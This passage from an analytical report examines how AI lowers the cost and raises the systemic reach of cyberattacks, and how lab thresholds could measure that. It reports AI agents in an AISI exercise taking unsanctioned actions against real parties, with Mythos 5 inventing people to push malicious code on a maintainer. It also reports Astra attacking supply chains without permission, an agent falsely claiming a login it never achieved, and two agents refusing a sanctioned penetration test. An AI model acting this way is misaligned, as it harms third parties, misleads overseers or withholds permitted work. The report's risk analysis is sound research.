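The economic argument doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face. A defender can discourage criminals by raising the cost of an attack or reducing the takings, but nobody weighed either before this attack. OpenAI had already paid for the computing as part of a test, and Hugging Face was a target only because it might hold answers. A firm too poor to interest any gang could also be attacked if its server seemed to hold something useful for an agent's task.

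An agent doesn't need a zero-day to cause this kind of trouble, so the incident supports the novelty criterion less than it seems to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it used the old methods of impersonation and social pressure. It tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

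After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. Retrospective tests led it to believe that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI also built a test in which models faced the hardest ExploitGym tasks with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But four weeks later, AISI reported that in simulations Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The temptations in the two tests differed, so Astra's restraint in the first is weak evidence of how it would behave in the second or on a real network.

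## When does the volume or speed of ordinary attacks become systemic harm?

An attack can disrupt a whole country without a zero-day or a new technique. In 2017 the NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage using stolen passwords and exploits for flaws that Microsoft had patched more than three months earlier. Most of that damage came from how fast it spread and how many organisations it stopped at once. Harm is systemic when it spreads across many organisations or overwhelms shared services, so that the total exceeds the sum of separate incidents. If cheaper and faster attacks make such events more likely, the case for the cost criterion is much stronger than the £40,000 ransoms suggest.

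### A thousand break-ins, spread out or all at once

Suppose ransomware closes 1,000 offices like the surveyors' over a 50-week working year, and each office loses £20,000 for every week it stays closed. The country has 40 recovery teams, and each team can restore one office a week. About 20 offices need help in a typical week, so half the teams are free and few offices have to wait. Each office stays closed for about a week, and together they lose about £20 million.

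Now suppose the same 1,000 attacks all happen on one Monday. The teams restore 40 offices a week, so the last 40 reopen in the twenty-fifth week. The average office stays closed for 13 weeks, and the total loss is £260 million. The technique and the victims are the same, but the loss is 13 times larger because all the offices need the same teams at the same time.

Insurance has a similar weakness. An insurer that covers 1,000 firms, each with a 5% chance of a £100,000 claim in a year, expects about 50 claims, or £5 million. If the attacks are independent, more than 70 claims would be very rare, and a reserve of £10 million is ample. But suppose all 1,000 firms rely on one product, and each year has a 5% chance of an attack that stops them all. The expected cost is still £5 million a year, but in a year with such an attack the insurer owes £100 million and its reserve covers only a tenth of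 that.

Simultaneous attacks also take away the alternatives to a disabled service. When one hospital turns ambulances away, the ambulances drive to another. If the same program has disabled every hospital in the region, patients have nowhere nearby to go, and the harm is no longer mainly financial.

### Shared software and self-spreading code

Organisations suffer losses at the same time mainly because they depend on the same products and suppliers. This can happen without an attacker, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

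Defenders can also come to depend on the same AI models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Every organisation that used them to find and fix flaws lost that help on the same day.

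An attacker normally has to do more work for each additional target. A worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, removes almost all of that work because infected computers spread it. The number of infected computers also grows exponentially at first. If it doubles every d seconds, one infected computer becomes 2^(t/d) after t seconds.

The number of computers infected by the Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. At that rate, infections would grow from one computer to 75,000, roughly Slammer's eventual total, in 138 seconds. The worm slowed down as its own traffic clogged the network, but it infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, faster than any organisation could have approved and installed a patch.

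Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI agents add failures that spread across infrastructure faster than people can respond. They don't measure this, and an agent that has to run a large model would probably spread much more slowly than the Slammer worm, which fitted into a single small packet. But a patch stopped Slammer because it could use only one flaw, whereas an agent might look for a different way into each machine. So far there is little public evidence of an agent that spreads this way. The nearest example Woodward and Rogoyski give is a set of open-source repositories containing malicious code, which AI coding agents copy into other projects without detecting it. They expect some of the effects to take weeks or months to appear.

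### Four attacks that needed no zero-day

Four well-known cases show how much damage familiar methods can do. The loss figures are rough, and they cover different things.

| Attack | How it worked | Was a fix available? | Estimated loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slammer, January 2003 | A worm used a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database software | Yes, for six months | About $1 billion |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Ransomware spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing | Yes, for two months | More than $4 billion |
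| NotPetya, June 2017 | A tampered software update, then the same flaw and stolen passwords | Yes for the flaw, but not for the passwords | About $10 billion |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Ransomware after a login with stolen credentials | There was nothing to patch, but the login page lacked a second check | About $3 billion to its owner |

The Slammer worm's traffic alone knocked out thousands of Bank of America cash machines and forced an emergency call centre near Seattle to switch to paper, even though the worm destroyed no files.

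WannaCry relied on EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had reportedly built and an anonymous group published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch in March. In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run NHS hospitals and other services, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The damage might have been much worse otherwise.

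NotPetya began in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for it. It also used stolen passwords, so it could infect patched computers. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

NotPetya also showed how a single event can strain insurers and courts. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded acts of war. Merck won in two New Jersey courts and settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack. By then, the insurance market Lloyd's of London had told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from cyber policies, so future victims may bear more of their losses.

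The Change Healthcare attack was different because the attackers broke into only one company, which handled about 15 billion transactions a year for American hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. When it disconnected its systems, pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance and hospitals couldn't send bills. In an American Hospital Association survey, 94% of responding hospitals reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. The company's owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom, less than a hundredth of what the attack cost it.

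Cheap attacks make this kind of event more likely even if each attempt is poor. If one attempt in 1,000 gets into a company like Change Healthcare, ten attempts have a 1% chance of success between them, and 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance. (That assumes the attempts are independent. A thousand tries with the same stolen password are no better than one.)

Both attacks of 2017 happened only after the EternalBlue exploit was public and the flaw had a patch. Supporters of the novelty criterion can reasonably argue that the dangerous step was the original discovery, when the flaw was still a zero-day, because EternalBlue was unusually good and criminals had nothing like it until somebody published it. But restricting only the discovery of new flaws would not cover the stage at which the harm occurred, and a model that writes reliable exploits for recently patched flaws could make that stage routine.

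Criminals' motives are a better reason for doubt. A gang with enough negotiators for twenty victims gains little by stopping 200,000 computers, and it attracts the attention of every government affected. WannaCry's ransoms came to a tiny fraction of the damage it caused. Worms this large seem more likely to come from states, vandals and mistakes than from criminals who want a steady income, so cheaper attacks may increase ordinary ransomware much more than they increase events like NotPetya.

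### How long owners have to patch

Two intervals determine how many systems an attack can reach: the time from the announcement of a flaw to the first attack, and the time from the first attack until attackers have reached most vulnerable systems. For the Slammer worm, the first was six months and the second was ten minutes. Owners who installed the patch in those six months were safe no matter how fast the worm spread.

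The first interval, from a patch to exploitation, has since shrunk from an average of 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, according to the security company Mandiant. Roughly 29% of the flaws on VulnCheck's 2025 list had no such interval, because attackers had used them by the day they were published.

Suppose 100,000 systems share a flaw, and every two weeks half of the owners who haven't yet installed the patch do so. The share still exposed after t days is

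0.5^(t/14)

| Attackers arrive after | Systems still exposed |
| --- | --- |
| 63 days | 4,400 |
| 5 days | 78,000 |
| 1 day | 95,000 |

Cutting the delay before attackers exploit a flaw from 63 days to five exposes about 18 times as many systems. Cutting it from five days to one adds only about another fifth, because few owners patch within five days. The second cut matters most to owners who patch quickly, since a firm that always patches within three days is safe from attackers who need five days but not from those who need one.

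### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Roughly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, so a serious flaw in it is close to the worst case for shared software. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two such flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use them to run code on a web server without logging in.

According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to turn it into an attack. Every proposed fix had serious drawbacks, such as breaking other software, and the work stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a way to use the flaw to run code. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day.

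Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits AI with helping Calif build working exploits. They corrupted a program's memory, which was an old technique, and the maintainers had known about the weakness for two years. AI helped prove that it could be exploited. Two teams identified the same cause on the same day, so attackers with similar tools could probably have found it too.

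The foundation planned to give the largest web hosts the fix in secret before publishing it, but information began to leak shortly before the release date. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. The foundation also accused another security company, Chainguard, of releasing the fix several hours early, which would have let attackers study it before most owners could install it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions.

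Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline rather than wait for the patch. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), an advisory from the European Union's cybersecurity service, told organisations that could not patch immediately to consider cutting internet-facing applications off from public networks. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Japanese banks and airlines had suspended services.

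Such shutdowns can make sense for each organisation and still cause collective harm. Suppose a day offline costs a bank £1 million, and staying online carries a 2% chance of a £100 million break-in. The expected loss from staying online is £2 million, so the bank should close. But if every bank closes for the same reason, customers have no other bank to switch to, and the economy loses all its banking services at once, even if no one has broken in.

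The attempts began before the patches and then multiplied within minutes. The timeline below combines Amazon's record of the first attempt, quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), with figures from CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) and counts from the internet company Cloudflare, reported by Constantin.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 17 October | First known attempt, on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
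| 21 October, 10:37 | CrowdSec, a security company, blocks its first request |
| 21 October, 13:34 | Official records of the two flaws appear |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |
| Within 45 minutes of the announcement | Cloudflare has seen tens of thousands of attempts |
| Within two hours | Hundreds of thousands |
| By early on 22 October | Millions |

Nobody knows how the attacker on 17 October learned of the flaws. The defenders were slow for mundane reasons. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the fixed version.

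The expected wave of break-ins did not come. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attack by 22 October. People running Mirai, the program that once took over cameras and routers, also tried to exploit the flaws, but Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, found no confirmed success by the 23rd. Three days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had set up in a way that favoured the attacker. Germany's cyber agency said the flaws were harder to exploit than it had expected. Tsai quotes one explanation, that an attack needs a particular sequence of requests to reach the same part of the server, and other visitors' requests interfere on a busy website.

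According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), the security company Dream found on 25 October that a more careful attacker had taken full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three belonged to a network affiliated with the US government. The attacker, whom Dream suspects of links to China, had started with about 19,000 exposed firewalls and narrowed them down to 240 targets. Dream also found AI coding and hacking tools on the attacker's machines. The number of attempts was a poor guide to the harm, because the millions of attempts Cloudflare reported led to no known mass break-in, while this attacker got in with a short list and an exploit tailored to one product.

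The flaws also persisted after the emergency. On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same line of attack. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

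By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The absence of a mass break-in doesn't settle this, because the secrecy, the early fixes for large hosts and the shutdowns may all have helped prevent one. Whittaker credits both the secrecy, which mostly held, and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The caution looks reasonable given the information available on 21 October. The episode is weaker evidence that AI makes mass exploitation easy, since many people had AI tools and a strong incentive to write an exploit that week, but few seem to have produced one that worked widely.

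It did show how few people maintain some shared software. The PHP Foundation's staff worked through weekends and around the clock. Since 1 July the security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, part of the wider backlog that AI vulnerability discovery has created. A second flaw as serious as PHP2Shell in the same week would have needed the same few experts.

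### Severe harm that arrives slowly

None of the four earlier attacks comes close to OpenAI's bar for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. NotPetya's $10 billion in damage is a twentieth of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean. An attack through more widely used software might reach it. If somebody wiped the systems at all 5.1 million addresses running PHP, an average loss of about $39,000 per address would total $200 billion. Many of those addresses belong to sites that would lose far less, though others host hundreds of sites each.

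OpenAI and Meta both add a condition about timing. OpenAI requires that people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or that the harm be inevitable because it has no feasible remedy. A worm that stops hospitals across a country meets this condition within hours, but a steady rise in ordinary crime may never meet it, however large the total.

Suppose cheap attacks cause an extra 500,000 break-ins a year, each costing the victim $100,000. The extra losses come to $50 billion a year, or $200 billion after four years. But the average daily loss is only $137 million, spread over about 1,370 organisations. Most of them recover, and governments and companies have four years to respond, so the later losses are not inevitable. The four-year total reaches OpenAI's figure but doesn't meet the timing condition. OpenAI doesn't specify a period for adding up the damage, and a one-year total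 would fall short of the figure too.

The exclusion has less effect than it might seem, because OpenAI uses the condition to choose which kinds of risk to track, and it already tracks cyber. The High threshold for cyber refers directly to the volume of existing attacks. But OpenAI defines all its High thresholds by how a model's capabilities contribute to severe harm, so a rise in crime that doesn't count as severe is a weaker reason to rate a model High. OpenAI says its other safeguards cover many less severe harms, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get enough attention.

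There is a good argument for treating slow harm differently, because safeguards before release are most valuable when a mistake cannot be corrected afterwards. If losses grow over several years, insurers can raise prices for careless firms, system owners can patch faster, and a developer can tighten the rules on a hosted model. A slow rise in losses also has many possible causes, as the history of ransomware shows, so it would be hard to tell how much one model contributed. Delaying every release that might add to ordinary crime would also delay the tools that defenders use to fix flaws.

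This argument depends on the response working. Police seizures of booters usually reduced attacks for only weeks, and ransomware payments rose more than fivefold between 2019 and 2023 although the problem was visibly growing. Harm is even harder to correct once a developer has released a model's weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish its weights in July 2026, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Nobody can recall such a model after downloads begin, so even the slow harm it causes could be impossible to fully correct.

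A slow rise in attacks can also use up the capacity needed for a sudden emergency. In the earlier example, 20 offices a week needed help and there were 40 recovery teams, which left 20 teams spare. If a worm then closed another 200 offices, the spare teams would clear the backlog in ten weeks. But if cheaper attacks, such as those that multiplied in autumn 2026, had gradually raised the normal load to 36 offices a week, only four teams would be spare and the same backlog would take 50 weeks to clear, even though none of the extra break-ins would meet the timing condition individually. At 41 offices a week, the queue would grow even without a worm.

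## Can a threshold be set on the cost of an attack?

For seven months in 2025, Google DeepMind had a cyber threshold based on the cost of an attack. A model reached it by helping enough with high-impact attacks to cut their overall cost by an order of magnitude, for example from $10,000 to $1,000 or less. This is harder to check than it looks, because the result depends on how the tester counts failures, how much of the attack the test covers, when the test takes place and what the tester assumes attackers already have.

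### Counting the failures

The price of one attempt says little by itself, because many attempts fail. The more useful figure is the cost per success:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

If an attempt costs $50 and one in 25 works, each success costs $1,250 on average. A model that costs $200 an attempt but works half the time is cheaper, at $400 per success.

This assumes that a failure costs nothing beyond the attempt itself. But an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose a rented server or a stolen password. If each failure costs an extra f, then

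cost per success = (cost per attempt + (1 − success rate) × f) / success rate

At $50 an attempt and a 10% success rate, each success costs $500 on average. If every failure also wastes $200 of equipment, the average rises to $2,300. Tests on networks that nobody is defending leave out the cost of these losses, so they understate the cost of attacking a network with a security team.

Small tests also give very rough success rates. Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. A true success rate from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce that result. If each attempt cost $50, the cost per success could be as low as $77 or as high as $750. The high figure is almost ten times the low one, a difference as large as the saving the test is supposed to detect. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would narrow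 the range to between $125 and $235.

The success rate also depends on the model's budget. Suppose a model always spends its whole budget, and succeeds 10% of the time with $100 and 80% of the time with $500. Each success then costs $1,000 on average with the smaller budget and $625 with the larger one. A tester who stopped at $100 would overestimate the attack's cost by 60%.

### The steps AI doesn't make cheaper

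The threshold applied to the cost of the whole attack. Suppose a $10,000 attack includes $8,000 for work that AI can do, such as finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and $2,000 for other things, such as renting servers and moving the money. If AI makes its part free, the attack still costs $2,000. That is only a fivefold reduction, so the model does not reach the threshold.

More generally, if AI makes a share s of the cost k times cheaper, the total falls by a factor of

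1 / (1 − s + s/k)

To cut the total cost of an attack tenfold, AI has to affect at least 90% of that cost. If it affects exactly 90%, that part must become free. If it affects 95%, that part must fall to one-nineteenth of its original cost.

Rodriguez and colleagues collected average costs for the seven stages of an attack. By those figures, a model that made the four most expensive stages free would cut the total cost less than sixfold. It would have to make the five most expensive free to reach a sixfold cut.

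A model that fails in this way may still do a lot of harm. In the earlier example of a million firms, cutting the cost of an attack to a fifth makes almost seven times as many of them worth attacking. Attackers can also redesign an attack to avoid the steps that stay expensive. A gang short of negotiators might demand the same ransom from every victim and refuse to negotiate.

The cost of human labour, which AI has to undercut, is uncertain too. Rodriguez and colleagues converted their experts' estimates from days of work to money using a salary of $500,000 a year. The average American penetration tester, who breaks into networks with the owner's permission, earns about $125,000. The choice of salary makes little difference to how the cost divides between stages, but it changes the cost of the same human labour fourfold.

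A single unusual attack can change the average even more. The experts' average cost for the final stage, actions on objectives, was $525,000, but only $16,500 when SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that spread through software updates, was excluded.

### A result that expires

Suppose a human team charges $10,000 for a successful attack and a model needs $13,000 of computing. The model fails the test badly because it makes the attack more expensive. But *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a year later the same capability would cost $1,000 and would just pass the test.

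Roodman and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach set scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, according to the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026).

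*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead puts the annual fall at five- to tenfold. It also cites research on two mathematics benchmarks, in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one and threefold on the other. Whether the $13,000 attack passes after a year depends on which rate is used.

| Annual fall in price | Cost after one year | Time until the attack costs $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
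| 5-fold | $2,600 | 19 months |
| 10-fold | $1,300 | 13 months |
| 13-fold | $1,000 | 12 months |
| 19-fold (the fastest of Epoch AI's five benchmarks) | $680 | 10 months |

A new capability may become cheap even sooner. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reached a given score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the initial pace held, the attack's cost would cross the threshold in about seven months.

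None of the five benchmarks involves hacking, and there are reasons to expect the cost of attacks to fall more slowly. One reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article that finishing real work also takes retries, checking and a person's approval, and expected the price of all that to fall much less steeply. Another pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so some of the fall comes from investors' money rather than better technology. Cheaper computing also doesn't reduce the $2,000 spent on servers and money laundering in the earlier example. An attack with that cost would never pass a tenfold test against a $10,000 baseline, because its total cost would have to fall to $1,000.

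Even so, if a developer tests a model only once, at release, the result may be out of date within months. The developer can allow for this by leaving a margin. A company that tests once a year and expects prices to fall 13-fold in that time should prepare its safeguards when the AI attack costs $13,000, rather than waiting until it costs $1,000. Google DeepMind already has "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model that might reach a capability level before the next round of tests, but it has not published one expressed in money.

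### Cheaper than what?

A tenfold saving also needs a baseline, and companies use different ones. OpenAI suggests comparing with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures added harm against "a baseline without generative AI", according to a footnote in its current framework. In its zero-day scenario, Meta compares a model with what would be feasible without frontier AI, so the baseline can include older and weaker models. Anthropic compares Fable 5 with other widely available models when deciding which vulnerabilities Fable 5 may look for.

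Suppose a new model can carry out a certain attack for $800. The table uses this and other invented prices to show how the same model can pass or fail.

| Baseline | Cost of the attack on that baseline | Saving with the new model | Tenfold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools of 2021 | $10,000 | 12.5-fold | Yes |
| Today's tools, no generative AI | $9,000 | 11-fold | Yes |
| Today's tools and older AI models | $4,000 | 5-fold | No |
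| Other public frontier models | $1,200 | 1.5-fold | No |

A fixed baseline such as 2021 captures the total fall in the cost of an attack, but eventually every new model exceeds the threshold and the test no longer distinguishes between them. The test also gets harder to apply as fewer people work without AI, because testers have to guess what an attack would cost without it. Comparing a model with its rivals isolates what one release adds. But if four releases in a row each halve the cost, attacks become 16 times cheaper even though no single release comes close to a tenfold saving.

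Google DeepMind uses both kinds of baseline, at different stages. It first judges whether a model reaches a dangerous capability level, using a baseline of no generative AI. If the model does, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and in doing so it may consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. It can therefore release a model it has judged dangerous, on the grounds that a less protected rival already offers the same help. This is more informative than a single comparison, because the finding of danger stays on record even when the company decides that its own release adds little risk.

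### The same flaw, rated twice

Anthropic faced the problem of the moving baseline in 2026, when it drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. Developers and governments had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

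The rating adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

Anthropic calls the first of these capability gain. It covers cost as well as novelty, because a jailbreak can get the top score by greatly speeding up experts' work. Unreliable output lowers the score, since an attacker who has to pick out the few good answers still needs an expert's judgement. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however widely it works. Anthropic can raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it.

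Its main example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw that month, when no other tool can, and counts that jailbreak as serious. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw, the capability gain over existing tools is zero, because every scanner already detects it.

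It seems right to judge a jailbreak by how much it adds to the tools attackers can already get, because blocking one that only does what a scanner does would take nothing away from an attacker who can download the scanner. But this would be a poor way to judge the total danger from AI. If all public models could break into unpatched office networks for $50, a jailbreak that got one more model to do it might score close to zero, even though the offices would be just as exposed.

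### Benchmarks with a price tag

Researchers have begun to report the monetary cost of AI attacks. These costs vary between tasks by much more than a tenfold threshold allows for.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. AI agents had up to three attempts to find a flaw, to exploit one after reading a report about it, or to patch one. Given the reports, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 27 of the 40 flaws for $63 of computing, or $2.34 each. The same agent exploited 22 for about 25 cents each when running GPT-4.1, and 15 for $13 each when running OpenAI's o3.

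So the cost per success differed about fiftyfold between models released within months of each other, and the most successful was not the cheapest. A developer that priced attacks using only its strongest model could miss a large saving from a weaker one. (The averages aren't perfectly comparable, because each model solved a different set of flaws and the easy ones cost less.)

Finding a flaw without the report was much harder. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with o3, succeeded on 5 of 40 tasks at about $25 each. Companies had paid an average of $744 for those discoveries, but this thirtyfold gap doesn't measure the saving, because a reward is what a company pays for a successful report rather than what the report cost to produce. Bounty hunters also spend time on searches that find nothing. A threshold on the cost of attack would not account for the 36 working patches that the same agent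 wrote for $1.25 each.

Every system in BountyBench contained a flaw that someone had already found. Anthropic's 2025 study *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* included a simulation in which agents examined 2,849 recent smart contracts with no known flaws. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money, so whoever exploits one can often take the funds directly. GPT-5 found two new flaws worth $3,694 in total, and the whole search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The cost per flaw found was $1,738, about 70 times what BountyBench suggests.

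The smart-contract study is unusual because it measures the takings as well as the cost, so it tests the profit condition directly. The search took in $218 more than it cost, but it had only two successes and could easily have made a loss with worse luck. Attacking smart contracts also avoids most of what makes other attacks expensive, since the attacker doesn't have to cross an office network or negotiate with a victim.

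### What a human tester costs

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) provides the most direct comparison with people. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers ran two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, and scored all the professionals and agents on their first ten hours of work.

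The paper's summary states that ARTEMIS placed second overall and that some versions cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. Both statements are true, but of different versions. The version that came second used a mixture of models and cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. The $18 version, which used GPT-5, came seventh.

The table gives the cost per valid finding. The last two rows cover the same ten people, first at $60 an hour and then at the flat fee of $2,000 the researchers actually paid.

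| Who | Valid findings in ten hours | Cost | Cost per valid finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | $182 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 9 | $590 | $66 |
| Average professional, by salary | 6.9 | $600 | $87 |
| Average professional, by fee | 6.9 | $2,000 | $290 |

The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cuts the cost about threefold compared with salaries and 9.6-fold compared with the fee, which is almost enough to pass a tenfold test. The model is the same in both comparisons. A criminal gang's labour could cost less than the salary or more than the fee, and there is no public price list to check.

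The agents' findings were also worse in some respects. Five of the GPT-5 version's 11 reports were invalid, and someone would have to check all 11. It once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the website had only sent it back to the login page. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for firm statistical conclusions. The university's staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have stopped, so getting caught had no consequences for people or agents.

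The software around a model also matters, so a threshold set on a model in effect applies to the best system anyone has built with it so far. GPT-5 made six valid findings when run in ARTEMIS and four in OpenAI's Codex, which stopped in under 20 minutes. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, although the models they ran on did not refuse it in ARTEMIS.

### Pricing a whole network

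The AI Security Institute's simulated networks cover more of an attack than a single flaw does. One of them, The Last Ones, would take a human expert 20 hours, which would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour. To pass a tenfold test, a model's cost per success would have to average $120 or less. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, so each attempt could cost no more than $36. A later version succeeded in six of ten, which would allow $72 per attempt.

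By autumn 2026 the saving on this part of an attack was probably more than tenfold. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the better-protected Zero Energy network used an estimated $50 of computing, and every completed run succeeded. At that price, the saving exceeds tenfold if people would need more than about eight hours to do the same work, and an expert needs 20 hours for the easier network. A setup error had given the model a head start, but even if a run cost $100, the saving would exceed tenfold if people needed more than about 17 hours.

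That result covers moving through an undefended network. It excludes the cost of evading a security team and collecting a ransom, and nobody has published a price for a complete attack that includes both. A cost threshold is therefore easier to justify for a defined task than for "high-impact attacks" in general. For outsiders to check the threshold, a developer would have to disclose which network or software was attacked, the price it assumed for a human doing the task, the date of the baseline, the spending limit and whether anyone was defending the target.

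### How Google tested Gemini

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to designing such a measurement. They proposed tracking a "basket of cyber goods", modelled on the basket of groceries and rents that statisticians use to measure inflation. The basket would hold typical attacks, chosen from real incidents and updated as criminals change their methods. Testers would compare how long a model and a person took over each stage and how often each succeeded. They would also assess how much skill the user needed and how easily the model could repeat the work on other targets. The result would be a "cost differential score" for the model.

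They didn't publish such a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used its results on the 50 hacking challenges to shade a chart of the stages where AI might cut costs, without giving amounts of money. The model solved only 11 challenges, but a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean a high cost. The model could run only 30 commands per challenge, and a model that fails nine times in ten is still cheap to use if each attempt costs a few cents.

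Later in 2025, while the tenfold threshold was in force, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for that capability level but not the level itself. That judgement also rested on hacking challenges. So Google used technical skill as a stand-in for cost, even though its own framework gave a figure for the saving. This may have been sensible, because challenges are easy to repeat and compare between models, but it means Google dropped the factor of ten without ever really testing it.

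### From cost to expected harm

Another approach gives up on a single cost figure and estimates the harm directly:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × harm per success

The research organisation SaferAI developed this approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It built nine models, each for a different kind of attack, and divided the attacks into steps. For each model it estimated how AI would change the four terms above.

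Some of those estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts give their figures separately, read one another's reasoning and then revise. Others came from language models playing the part of experts. Both sets of estimates were of what a given score on a hacking benchmark, such as BountyBench, would mean for a real attacker. SaferAI then combined the uncertainties using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the estimated ranges.

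This approach shows where a conclusion comes from. Someone who thinks the success rate is too high can change it and see how much the result changes. The approach can also include harm from many small attacks, which a test of one attacker's costs would miss. But the terms are multiplied together, so their errors compound. If each of the four terms could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the total could plausibly be nine times too high or too low.

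The link between benchmark scores and success in real attacks is also a matter of opinion. No experiment shows how much more often a gang succeeds when its model's score rises from 40% to 60%. Experts who have never seen a criminal use such a model may share the same mistaken assumptions, and the language models may have learned those assumptions from the experts' writing.

### How attackers respond to lower prices

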